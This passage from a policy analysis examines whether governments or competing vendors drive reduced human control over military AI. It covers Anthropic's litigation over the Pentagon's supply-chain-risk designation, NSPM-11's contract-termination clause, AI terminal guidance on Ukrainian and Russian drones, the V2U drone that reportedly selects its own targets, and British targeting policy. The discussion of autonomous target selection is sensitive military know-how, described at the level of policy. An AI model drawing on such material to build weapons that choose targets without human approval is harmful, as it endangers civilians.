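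The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they cited the "active military conflict". On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

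Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that this law covers "any person" who might manipulate a technology so that it fails to work as the government needs. He considered it manipulation to train Claude to refuse some tasks, as Anthropic does. He said the company's good intentions didn't matter, because the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Claude would fail to do a lawful task when commanders needed it.

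By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that they rejected the free speech claim because they thought Anthropic was excluded for refusing the contract terms.

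Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive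 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported by late November.

Other vendors would draw different lessons from the two courts' accounts of the government's motive. If Lin is right, Anthropic's mistake was to argue in public, and a vendor that negotiated quietly might keep its limits. She thought it plausible that the government would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it. On the D.C. Circuit's account, refusing the terms was enough to prompt the government's action, so a vendor couldn't protect itself by keeping quiet.

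### Who gained the business?

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the time of the break. Amodei told employees that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He was criticising a competitor hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his company, so his word alone doesn't show that OpenAI gave up a protection Anthropic had kept. Lin quotes his criticism but not OpenAI's contract.

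Whether OpenAI undercut Anthropic on human control depends on how their contracts compare on three points: whether OpenAI's forbids autonomous weapons outright or only where law and Pentagon policy already do, whether that limit would survive a change in policy, and who could enforce it and how. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked the uses that Anthropic refused to allow, the Pentagon would have changed suppliers without reducing human control. But if they only repeated existing policy, it would have obtained the freedom that Anthropic had denied it.

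According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and so did several technology trade associations. The associations had a commercial reason as well as a principled one. In California, trade groups told the court that their members feared the government might treat them as it had treated Anthropic.

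Smaller military AI companies also say they gained business. The American Bazaar reports the experience of three:

- Smack Technologies, a startup with 19 employees, says the military has asked it for more products and demonstrations.
- EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, which came through within weeks of the dispute. Its chief executive said he "can't prove" a connection but suspected one.
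- Second Front, which helps other companies get their software onto secure Pentagon networks, reports a "massive increase in demand".

All three have an interest in seeming popular, and none claimed to have won work by allowing a use that Anthropic had refused. A Pentagon technologist gave another reason for the new interest, saying the department had realised how heavily it depended on one AI provider and wanted more. It might also have sought more providers after a long outage or a steep price rise.

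### The clause on ending contracts

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered the update of the autonomy directive, extended the pressure to other vendors. It directs national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes contracts in which such a company is a subcontractor.

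Agencies can end a contract "for convenience", which doesn't require the company to have done anything wrong, or "for default", which blames the company and can hurt its chances of winning later work. They can also grant a waiver of up to one year, for example when an operation depends on the product. The agency's head must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

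Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads the clause as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* agrees and says many people consider the clause a response to the Anthropic dispute. The drafters probably had this in mind, but the White House text doesn't mention limits on use. The closest it comes is a policy that no company may be able to "prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on.

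A cautious vendor could argue that a contractual limit gives it no such capability, because the Pentagon is physically able to ignore the limit. That argument is weaker for a model trained to refuse certain orders. The vendor could also point out that one refusal isn't a pattern, and that NSPM-11 requires military AI to be reliable. But few companies will want to risk their government business on these arguments, especially after the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

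Before 2026, a vendor that refused to allow a particular use mainly risked losing that contract. Now it could also lose its other national security contracts and its work for larger contractors. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* calls the clause unusually consequential for industry for this reason. A company that builds command software also has a new reason to avoid components from a vendor known for refusing, even if it agrees with the vendor's limits.

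Anthropic's own figures suggest that a wider exclusion can cost a supplier far more than losing a contract. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while it estimated in court that the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the measures would cost at least 20 times as much as losing the agreement for a year. However, Anthropic had a reason to make the damage look large, and Hegseth's February ban went further than NSPM-11 does, because it barred contractors from any dealings with the company.

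The waivers leave some room for bargaining. An agency can keep a vendor that restricts how its product is used for a year if it can't manage without the product, but not if a rival offers something just as good. How much a vendor stands to lose under NSPM-11 by insisting on restrictions therefore still depends partly on competition.

### Does the dispute favour state demand or supplier push?

The state-demand explanation correctly predicts that governments will override vendors who ask for restraint. Anthropic offered a product with a limit on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded that the limit be removed. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause for all AI contracts before OpenAI announced its deal. In this case at least, the Pentagon wrote the permissive term and the vendors had to decide whether to accept it.

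This is strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, but weaker evidence that it wanted less human control. The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. It may have been keeping that option for later, or it may have objected to any limit set by a private company, even one it didn't want to break.

Supporters of the supplier-push explanation can cite Hegseth's statement to Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" to choose from. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for about two years, while it depended heavily on one AI provider. It may have become less tolerant of them because the alternatives had improved. But its leaders had also changed since 2024, and it made the demand while planning a much wider deployment, so the timing doesn't show that better alternatives caused the change.

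The Pentagon seems to have found Claude hard to replace, so competition alone probably wouldn't have given it everything it wanted. With good substitutes, it could have let the agreement lapse and bought from another supplier, a switch Anthropic had offered to make easier. Instead, Hegseth threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, gave the military six months to replace it, and let Michael keep negotiating after the designation. As Toh and Mullins reported, the military then struggled to remove Claude from important systems. In April, officials were also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model.

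The government used its legal powers as well as competition. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but it can't forbid thousands of other companies to deal with that supplier. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its rehearing petition that US companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A vendor that loosens its terms after watching the dispute may fear the government more than it fears its competitors. The result would look much like a race between vendors to drop restrictions, even though the state had caused it.

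The evidence for such a race is thin. The clearest sign that suppliers were driving it would be a rival that started with Anthropic's limits and gave them up to win the work. Hegseth said the other vendors had never raised these concerns. If that is true, they had no such limits to give up. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks because its customer demanded it, though the presence of rivals may have made the demand harder to resist.

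### What this means for makers of weapons

Anthropic sells a general-purpose model, and most military uses of it don't involve choosing targets, so the company could keep two prohibitions and still offer nearly everything else. A company that makes only attack drones can't avoid the question of lethal force so easily, and it usually has fewer other customers. If the Pentagon would punish a company with large civilian sales for insisting on a limit, a drone startup waiting for its first big order has even more reason to give in.

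The reliability argument may not apply to other weapons software either. Amodei was describing the behaviour of Claude, a language model. A drone that recognises tanks from their shape and heat uses different software, which may be more reliable than Claude at that task, or less. The drone's maker would need its own test results to justify a similar limit.

In one respect, though, a weapons maker may find restraint easier. It can build in an approval step so that the drone doesn't fire until a soldier agrees. This gives control to the soldier, whereas Anthropic's contract let a company forbid a use that military commanders might have approved. The Pentagon's complaint about corporate vetoes wouldn't apply to an approval step that it had ordered. But the complaint could apply if the maker refused to sell a version without the step, and so might the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about deliberately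 built restrictions.

The dispute is therefore evidence mainly about vendors who try to keep a limit against the buyer's wishes. A drone maker that never objects leaves no such record. It may agree with the military, fear losing the contract, or never have thought about who should approve a strike.

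## Do Ukraine, Russia and China point to the battlefield or to the market?

Ukrainian drone makers, unlike Anthropic, have sold to soldiers whose drones kept missing because Russian jammers had cut the radio link. Ukrainian jammers cause Russian crews the same problem. Both armies therefore have a military reason to want autonomy, but they buy from industries that work differently, so comparing them is a rough test of whether competition between vendors reduces human control. China is a third case, with a huge drone industry but no comparable war in which to try out its products.

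### What jamming does to a drone

A small attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out both signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable ones protect a tank or gun out to about 200 or 300 metres, while larger ones with their own generators disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers often interfere with its own drones too.

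Pilots can also lose the link when a hill or a building blocks the signal. Even a working link may deliver the video two or three seconds late. A truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers toward the truck's position on the screen may well miss it.

Terminal guidance gets around these problems. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot flies toward the target area. If jamming gets bad on the way, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target on the video, confirms it by eye and locks on. After that the drone steers itself, although the pilot can still adjust its path if the link survives.

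Ukrainian software used to recognise targets from about 300 metres and now does so from an average of 1 km in combat. At 300 metres, a portable jammer might have cut the link just as the pilot was trying to lock on. The pilot can now lock on about 700 metres before the drone reaches the jamming.

Local jamming gives militaries a reason to give up the chance to call off an attack, but not to let software choose the target, because a pilot who can see the target from a kilometre away can still choose it. Jamming over a wide area gives them a stronger reason to let software choose. If the link fails 20 km from the target, the drone must either fly to a place that somebody chose before launch or look for a target by itself.

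Pilots can also beat jamming while staying in control until impact. Both armies fly some drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, but the cable's weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry and how long it can fly, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The American-made Hornet drone instead hides its pilot's radio signal among civilian wifi traffic, according to a Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

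### How much better do the drones hit?

Most of the figures come from people who use the drones, sell them or want more of them. CSIS took its hit rates from interviews, not from a controlled trial. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, also estimated how many AI-guided drones Ukraine wanted to buy in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The number of Hornets comes from one unnamed defence source, who spoke to the military publisher Janes for Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, made the broadest claim, quoted in Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026).

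| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of small drones that a pilot steers all the way | 10–15%; 30–50% for very skilled pilots | Front-line operators, in CSIS |
| Hit rate with terminal guidance | About 70–80% | Interviews, in CSIS |
| Price of a guidance module | $50–100 | The Fourth Law, which makes one, in CSIS |
| AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine's 2024 purchases | 10,000 out of nearly 2 million | CSIS |
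| AI-guided share that Ukraine wanted for 2025 | At least half | Bondar's estimate, in Breaking Defense |
| Hornets used in the three months to September 2026 | More than 10,000, most of them with AI guidance | One defence source, in Rozouvan |
| Share of all strikes by drones of any kind | More than 95% | Fedorov, in Tech.eu |

The hit rates, at least, are consistent with what operators told CSIS. If one drone in eight hits, a crew needs eight drones per hit on average, and if three in four hit, it needs 1.3. Operators said they now often use one or two drones on a target where they once used eight or nine. If a drone costs a hypothetical $500, each hit costs $4,000 without terminal guidance and $800 with a $100 module. An army would want that saving regardless of how many companies sold the module.

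Terminal guidance less than doubles the hit rate of a skilled pilot, who already hits 40% of the time. It mostly helps ordinary soldiers, who can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, and this matters to a country with far fewer soldiers than its enemy. Operators also count a strike as a hit if it lands within a reasonable distance of the aiming point, so a hit may damage a tank without destroying it.

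The 95% figure includes drones that people steer by hand, so it doesn't show how common AI guidance is. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on mid-range ones in the spring of 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said of a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

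Mid-range drones cost thousands of dollars each. In May 2026 analysts counted 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Dividing those strikes by the number of Hornets would not give a hit rate, because the periods and kinds of target differ and analysts probably see only some of the strikes.

### Seven hundred makers and one main customer

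Fedorov says Ukraine has more than 700 drone makers. Many buy their guidance software rather than write it. It comes in a module about the size of a bar of soap, which contains a chip and sometimes a camera and fits drones from many manufacturers. The Fourth Law says dozens of drone makers use its module. A drone maker that dislikes one module can try another, so the guidance companies have to compete on the functions that take over work from the pilot.

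The state does much to make this competition possible. Ukraine's defence ministry has collected and labelled a large set of battlefield images, and approved companies can train their recognition software on it without taking the images away. Brave1, the government's defence technology platform, supports companies and runs an online market where military units choose equipment. Units earn points for strikes they can confirm on video and can spend those points in the market.

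Such a scheme strongly rewards terminal guidance. A unit whose drones hit 75% of the time earns six times as many points per drone as one with a 12.5% hit rate, and it will use the points to buy more of what worked. A pilot who turns away because a farmer has come into view earns no points. But somebody has to film the strike, so units have a reason to keep a person watching, if only through a second drone.

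### Did the soldiers or the makers ask first?

Terminal guidance addressed a problem that soldiers at the front had already complained about. Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* also treats greater autonomy as a way to avoid Russian jamming. But Ukraine ordered its 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 because early systems had already proved effective in combat. The supplier-push explanation predicts this sequence, in which the product comes before the official purchase.

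A supplier can understand a military problem before its official customer does, as the American drone maker Skydio did. It built its X2 drone to US requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting enemies with little or no jamming equipment. The X2 used fixed frequencies and failed in Ukraine in 2022, as Skydio's staff had warned it would. They then visited Ukraine more than 30 times in two years while developing a replacement that resists jamming. Skydio's drones mainly do reconnaissance, so the company corrected a bad requirement without affecting the decision to fire.

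Manufacturers seem to be ahead of soldiers in letting drones choose targets. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that recognises tanks and artillery, but also infantry, civilian cars and minivans. Users can load a mission that tells the drone to search a set zone and destroy targets there without any communications. The Fourth Law plans to automate drones in five steps, starting with terminal guidance, followed by bomb release, targeting, navigation without satellites, and finally takeoff and landing. Its founder wants a pilot to pick a point on the map and leave the drone to do the rest in radio silence.

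CSIS found that this plan is typical of how Ukrainian companies approach autonomy. Yet the military officials it interviewed said people should keep making the decisions to engage. The difference between what companies plan to sell and what officials say they want is the best Ukrainian evidence for the supplier-push explanation.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The same officials want to take soldiers out of direct combat entirely, because Russia has so many more of them, and to use as much autonomy as helps. A company could reasonably take that as an invitation to offer more autonomy. CSIS lists both pressure from the enemy and "market dynamics" among the factors that have pushed Ukraine toward autonomy, and doesn't rank them.

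In 2026 the Ukrainian state itself asked for more autonomy in interceptors, the drones that ram or blow up other drones. Terminal guidance and automatic target detection for interceptors are among the Defence Forces' priorities that year, according to the news item *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, and dozens of companies are working on guidance for them. As with the Phalanx gun, this is little evidence of whether Ukraine would let software choose people or vehicles to attack.

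### Approval without a legal definition

CSIS reports that Ukraine has no definition of an autonomous weapon in law or official policy, and that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for any drone without a crew. Commanders say they keep a human in the loop, but CSIS describes this partly as operators being able to override the drone, which is closer to a human on the loop. Since there is no written standard, a unit could move from approving attacks to supervising them without breaking or changing any rule.

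Operators already have less control over the drones Ukraine flies deep into Russia. CSIS describes the Lyutyi, which has hit many Russian oil refineries, as flying parts of its route by itself while an operator handles most of the final approach. By June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for that approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). These drones navigate by comparing the ground below with satellite images.

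Automating the last few kilometres of the flight removes fairly little human control when the target is a refinery, because people choose the building long before takeoff and it can't move. Before a Lyutyi mission, one operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages covering the target, its air defences and the flight minute by minute. People might still want to call off the attack if they learned that the building had filled with civilians.

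The Hornet is harder to judge. It is made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who once chaired the Pentagon's innovation board. Janes says its optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. RSIS says only that it homes in on targets semi-autonomously, and the Russian blogger's claim about a hidden radio link suggests that a pilot can take part. If the pilot picks the truck, the Hornet is using terminal guidance over a long distance, but if the drone attacks any truck it finds on a given road, Ukraine has been running area searches with about 110 drones a day.

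That second possibility would be important evidence for the supplier-push explanation, since a foreign company built the targeting software in-house, but its weight would depend on what Ukraine had asked for. Janes reports that Russia's state news agency Tass quoted a security source as saying that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia follow preset routes, while operators actively control those aimed at the most valuable targets. If that is right, Ukraine keeps people most involved where a miss would matter most, which suggests a commander's priorities more than a vendor's.

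### A defence minister becomes an investor

President Zelenskyy dismissed Defense Minister Fedorov in July 2026. On 26 September, at a technology conference in Lviv, Fedorov called for a "new Manhattan Project" and launched the Army of Robots, which aims to replace infantry with machines in the most dangerous front-line jobs (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*). He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and an assault without infantry to succeed within a year (The Indian Express, *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*).

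The initiative is private. Fedorov is also setting up an investment fund to back existing companies and create new ones around technology he considers critical, including cheap AI-powered missiles. The fund's first lead investor is Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir. Fedorov helped build the state's drone programme and will know the army better than most sellers do. He will now profit if it buys what his companies make.

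The Army of Robots could still leave decisions to people. Its promotional video shows them controlling the robots from a safe distance. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces had already attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones, all remotely operated, and no infantry. A soldier moved from a trench to a bunker can still make every decision. But if jamming cuts the robots off from their operators, their makers will face the same choice that drone makers faced.

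Fedorov's career fits either explanation. As a minister, he answered to voters and soldiers, and he promoted autonomy to save soldiers' lives. He can now create the supply first and look for the requirement afterwards.

### Russia's garages and its state contractors

Russia's government plans from the top. It wants to make 130,000 larger drones a year by 2030, and a presidential decree names AI and uncrewed systems among its priorities. But successful drones often start outside the official arms industry, according to a CSIS study of Russia that draws on official documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. This makes Russia a less useful comparison with Ukraine than it would be if its arms industry simply carried out the government's plans.

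Volunteers designed the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, in garage workshops. It reached the front by May 2024, and the state later paid for mass production. All the versions now in mass production have simple terminal guidance. An operator locks on, and the drone follows a moving patch of contrast but cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. The first model reportedly cost about $300, against roughly $50,000 for the better-known Lancet. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the later Molniya-2 and 400 Lancets.

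Kronshtadt, which depended on government contracts and was the supplier most like a state arsenal, did much worse. It promised the most autonomy but delivered very little. It began promoting drone swarms in 2021, and CSIS found no evidence that Russia has ever fielded them. By August 2025 industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt. Sanctions, debts and the loss of an investor all contributed, so its troubles can't be blamed on a lack of competition alone.

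Russia therefore has competition too. Workshops compete for soldiers' attention, and the state pays for the designs that survive. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, has praised this "garage-level" production, and in August 2025 the arms maker Kalashnikov joined a volunteer network to pick independent designs for larger production. Russia seems to have a market, but a rougher one with a stronger state as the final buyer.

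### How solid is the evidence on drones that choose their targets?

The main Russian case is the V2U strike drone. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that it could use AI to search for and select targets (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). Operators could also fly that version by hand through a Ukrainian mobile phone network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*. CSIS has since gathered more evidence and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

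| Evidence in CSIS | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An Nvidia computer that reportedly runs object-recognition software | The drone can recognise vehicles and people on board | It may use this only to navigate or to track a target already chosen |
| No modem in drones recovered in October and November 2025 | Nobody steers or supervises it in flight | It may fly to a point or an image that somebody loaded beforehand |
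| In May 2025, seven drones left their planned route, circled over vehicles and civilians, then attacked | The software reacted to what it saw | Drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a person may have redirected them |
| Painted wing markings and loose formations | The drones recognise and follow each other | CSIS itself calls this an inference |

The missing modem is the strongest evidence, because anyone with the wreckage can check it. It shows that no one could have called off the attack over a phone network. Whether the drone chose its target depends on the software, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautions that a lot depends on how well the Russians trained it. A drone that is free to choose its targets might still choose them badly.

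In the best-documented fatal case, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. The New York Times, as summarised by The Insider, spoke to Ukrainian officers and to specialists who had examined the wreckage. They said that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software, apparently trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the target there. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up short of the tanks.

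Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Whether this is right depends on what "in the loop" means. People chose the petrol station and software chose which object in it to hit, so the authorisation covered a much smaller area than fifty kilometres of road would. A piloted drone sent to blow up a petrol station could easily have killed the same people, but the reported design gave nobody the chance to see them and turn away, since investigators found no radio for continuous remote control. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainians and is hard to verify independently, as Mathrubhumi's *Nvidia-powered Russian AI drones can select targets without human control* notes.

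Other claims have weaker support. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relies on a single Ukrainian general, who says that a new version of the Shahed drone finds and ranks its own targets. DroneXL reports that, according to Anthropic, a freelance Russian team used the company's coding tool to write swarm software that picks targets, including people, with no human veto. If so, outsiders were offering target selection to the Russian side, or at least preparing to, but writing such software is only an early step toward getting an army to use it.

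Ukraine has good reason to publicise Russian autonomous weapons that contain American chips, because it wants tighter sanctions and more help. But its specialists don't accept every alarming claim. When a Russian Lancet drone appeared to home in on a fast Ukrainian naval drone by itself, they studied the footage and told CSIS that a person had probably steered it. Russian manufacturers have also advertised more autonomy than anyone has found in their drones.

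### China

China's official position sounds stricter than the American one, but it applies only to a very narrowly defined class of weapons. In 2018 its delegation told the UN talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. To meet China's definition, a weapon would have to be, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that searched for its own targets but had a cut-off switch would fall outside that definition.

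The evidence on Chinese practice is much poorer than the evidence on Russia. China has displayed uncrewed aircraft designed to fly beside crewed fighters, and drones that launch smaller drones, but observers can't tell from a parade or an air show who approves a strike. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes little about how it would use these machines, and it hasn't fought recently, so no enemy has been able to recover their wreckage from combat.

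China isn't an example of a military without commercial suppliers either. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined PLA contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many newer private firms among the winners of AI work, alongside the state-owned arms companies. China's civilian drone industry is the largest in the world and has plenty of competition. If the PLA turned out to have handed target selection to software, the cause could be its planners, its rivalry with the US, its vendors or all three.

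### Necessity and pace

The best evidence of drones choosing targets without a link to an operator comes from Russia, although Ukraine has the more open market, with hundreds of makers and foreign investors such as Karp and Schmidt. If the supplier-push explanation is right, Ukraine should give its weapons more freedom than Russia does. The evidence therefore counts against a strong version of that explanation, in which more competition reliably means less human control.

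The comparison is weaker evidence than it might be, because the armies differ in other ways. Ukraine depends on Western governments that care how it fights, and many of its drones fly over its own citizens. CSIS notes that Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. The public evidence is also uneven, because Ukrainian specialists take Russian drones apart and publish what they find, while Ukrainian officials refuse to discuss the technology in their own long-range drones. Russia would therefore look further ahead to outsiders even if both sides had gone equally far.

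The comparison also can't show whether competition is necessary for militaries to reduce human control, because all three countries have some competition. The older air defences are better evidence on that question. Jamming was reason enough for the Ukrainian and Russian armies to accept terminal guidance, and they would very probably have wanted it even if a state arsenal had supplied it.

They might have waited longer for it, though. Russia's garage workshops got cheap terminal guidance into mass production while Kronshtadt was still presenting its swarms. In Ukraine, it made up 0.5% of purchases in 2024 and was in large-scale use the following year. Some of this speed came from the war itself, because both armies could find out within weeks what worked and drop what didn't. Cheap civilian electronics also helped everybody. CSIS traced 57% of the AI-related processors found in Russian drones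 to American companies, which had made most of them for ordinary customers.

It is much less clear that competition speeds up the next step, from drones that steer themselves to drones that choose their own targets. Ukrainian companies are working toward it. Accounts of Russia's V2U include the names of firms that supplied its parts, but not of the person who first proposed that it select targets. Better evidence would come from places where jamming is weak. Jamming is the main military justification for letting drones choose their own targets, so if an army did this where jamming was weak, the most likely remaining reason would be needing fewer pilots, a benefit that vendors advertise and short-handed armies want.

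## Do allies that buy from the same kind of vendors keep the same human control?

Britain, Germany and Australia aren't fighting for survival, so they have more time than Ukraine to decide what software should do. They also share suppliers. Anduril sells to the American, British and Australian armed forces, while Helsing, a German startup, has contracts with Britain and Germany. Britain and Germany worry mainly about Russia, while Australia and the US worry mainly about China. If vendors determine how much human control a military keeps, these buyers should end up with similar arrangements whatever their official rules, but if governments do, different rules should lead to different weapons, or at least to different ways of using the same ones.

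### A flexible British standard

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", requires weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. The ministry decides what is appropriate, much as the Pentagon does with its "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Involvement" may also require less than "judgment", since a technician who loads a list of targets is involved in the attack even if she never considers whether it should happen.

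In 2024 the British government told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It defined them as weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". Suppose a British drone searches ten kilometres of road and attacks any military truck it recognises. The ministry might decide that the officer who chose the road and the time limit was involved enough. The drone would then not be fully autonomous by the British definition, and Britain could buy it without breaking its word. The Pentagon would still class it as an autonomous weapon.

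*Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the standard "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That goes a little too far, because the standard would presumably rule out a weapon that nobody was responsible for. But a vendor can't tell from it whether to include an approval step.

In 2014 Lord Astor described a stricter British position, telling Parliament that a person had to authorise every weapon release, even with the Phalanx gun. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, lists Phalanx among automatic air defences, which by one estimate 89 countries use. Astor was describing operations at the time, whereas the 2022 policy is a general standard, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 2022 wording doesn't rule out the truck-hunting drone, but a requirement that a person authorise every release would have.

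### Taking the human out "when required"

On 30 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop. But he said Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because adversaries wouldn't care about having one.

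Carns also said that his view fitted current policy and that Britain would stick to its rules. He was probably right, given how flexible the policy is. International law experts told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment bans removing people from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could put heavy pressure on the laws about responsibility and civilian protection. Carns pointed out that some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

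How much control people keep over when software chooses targets depends largely on who decides that removing the human is "required". They keep a good deal if a minister has to agree before each operation, but much less if a junior officer can change the setting whenever the radio link fails. Carns's remarks are compatible with either arrangement.

The UK government has not publicly settled the question. In February 2026 it began reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems, saying the rules had to suit "the current era of threat". On 10 June it published the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), which presents faster decisions as one way AI has changed the battlefield. At the end of that month, the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) promised "clear policy frameworks" for the responsible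 use of AI, but its chapters on AI, land forces and munitions don't set a rule on who must approve a strike.

Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that his government has increased its ambitions for military AI, and they want it to make testing mandatory. When a House of Lords committee urged an earlier government to "proceed with caution" on autonomous weapons, the government replied that caution was already part of its whole approach, Computer Weekly reports.

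### Asgard

Project Asgard is the British Army's system for linking drones and other sensors to AI software and weapons to help soldiers find and hit targets faster. British troops in Estonia already use it. The Ministry of Defence spent £100 million on it over two years and plans to spend another £370 million over the next four. Asgard will connect to a larger Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to link the "sensors, deciders, and effectors" of all the armed forces at a cost of £1.8 billion. The investment plan doesn't define "deciders", so it's unclear whether the term refers only to people.

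In July 2025 the ministry invited companies to develop AI for the "Decide" part of the targeting cycle, according to Drone Wars UK. The tender asked for software to support decisions rather than make them. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 suppliers. Computer Weekly's list includes Anduril and Helsing as well as Oracle, BT and Deloitte.

The order of events partly fits the supplier-push explanation. In May 2025, two months before the tender, the Army tried elements of Asgard with industry partners during an exercise in Estonia, so officers had already seen some of what such software could do when the ministry asked for more of it.

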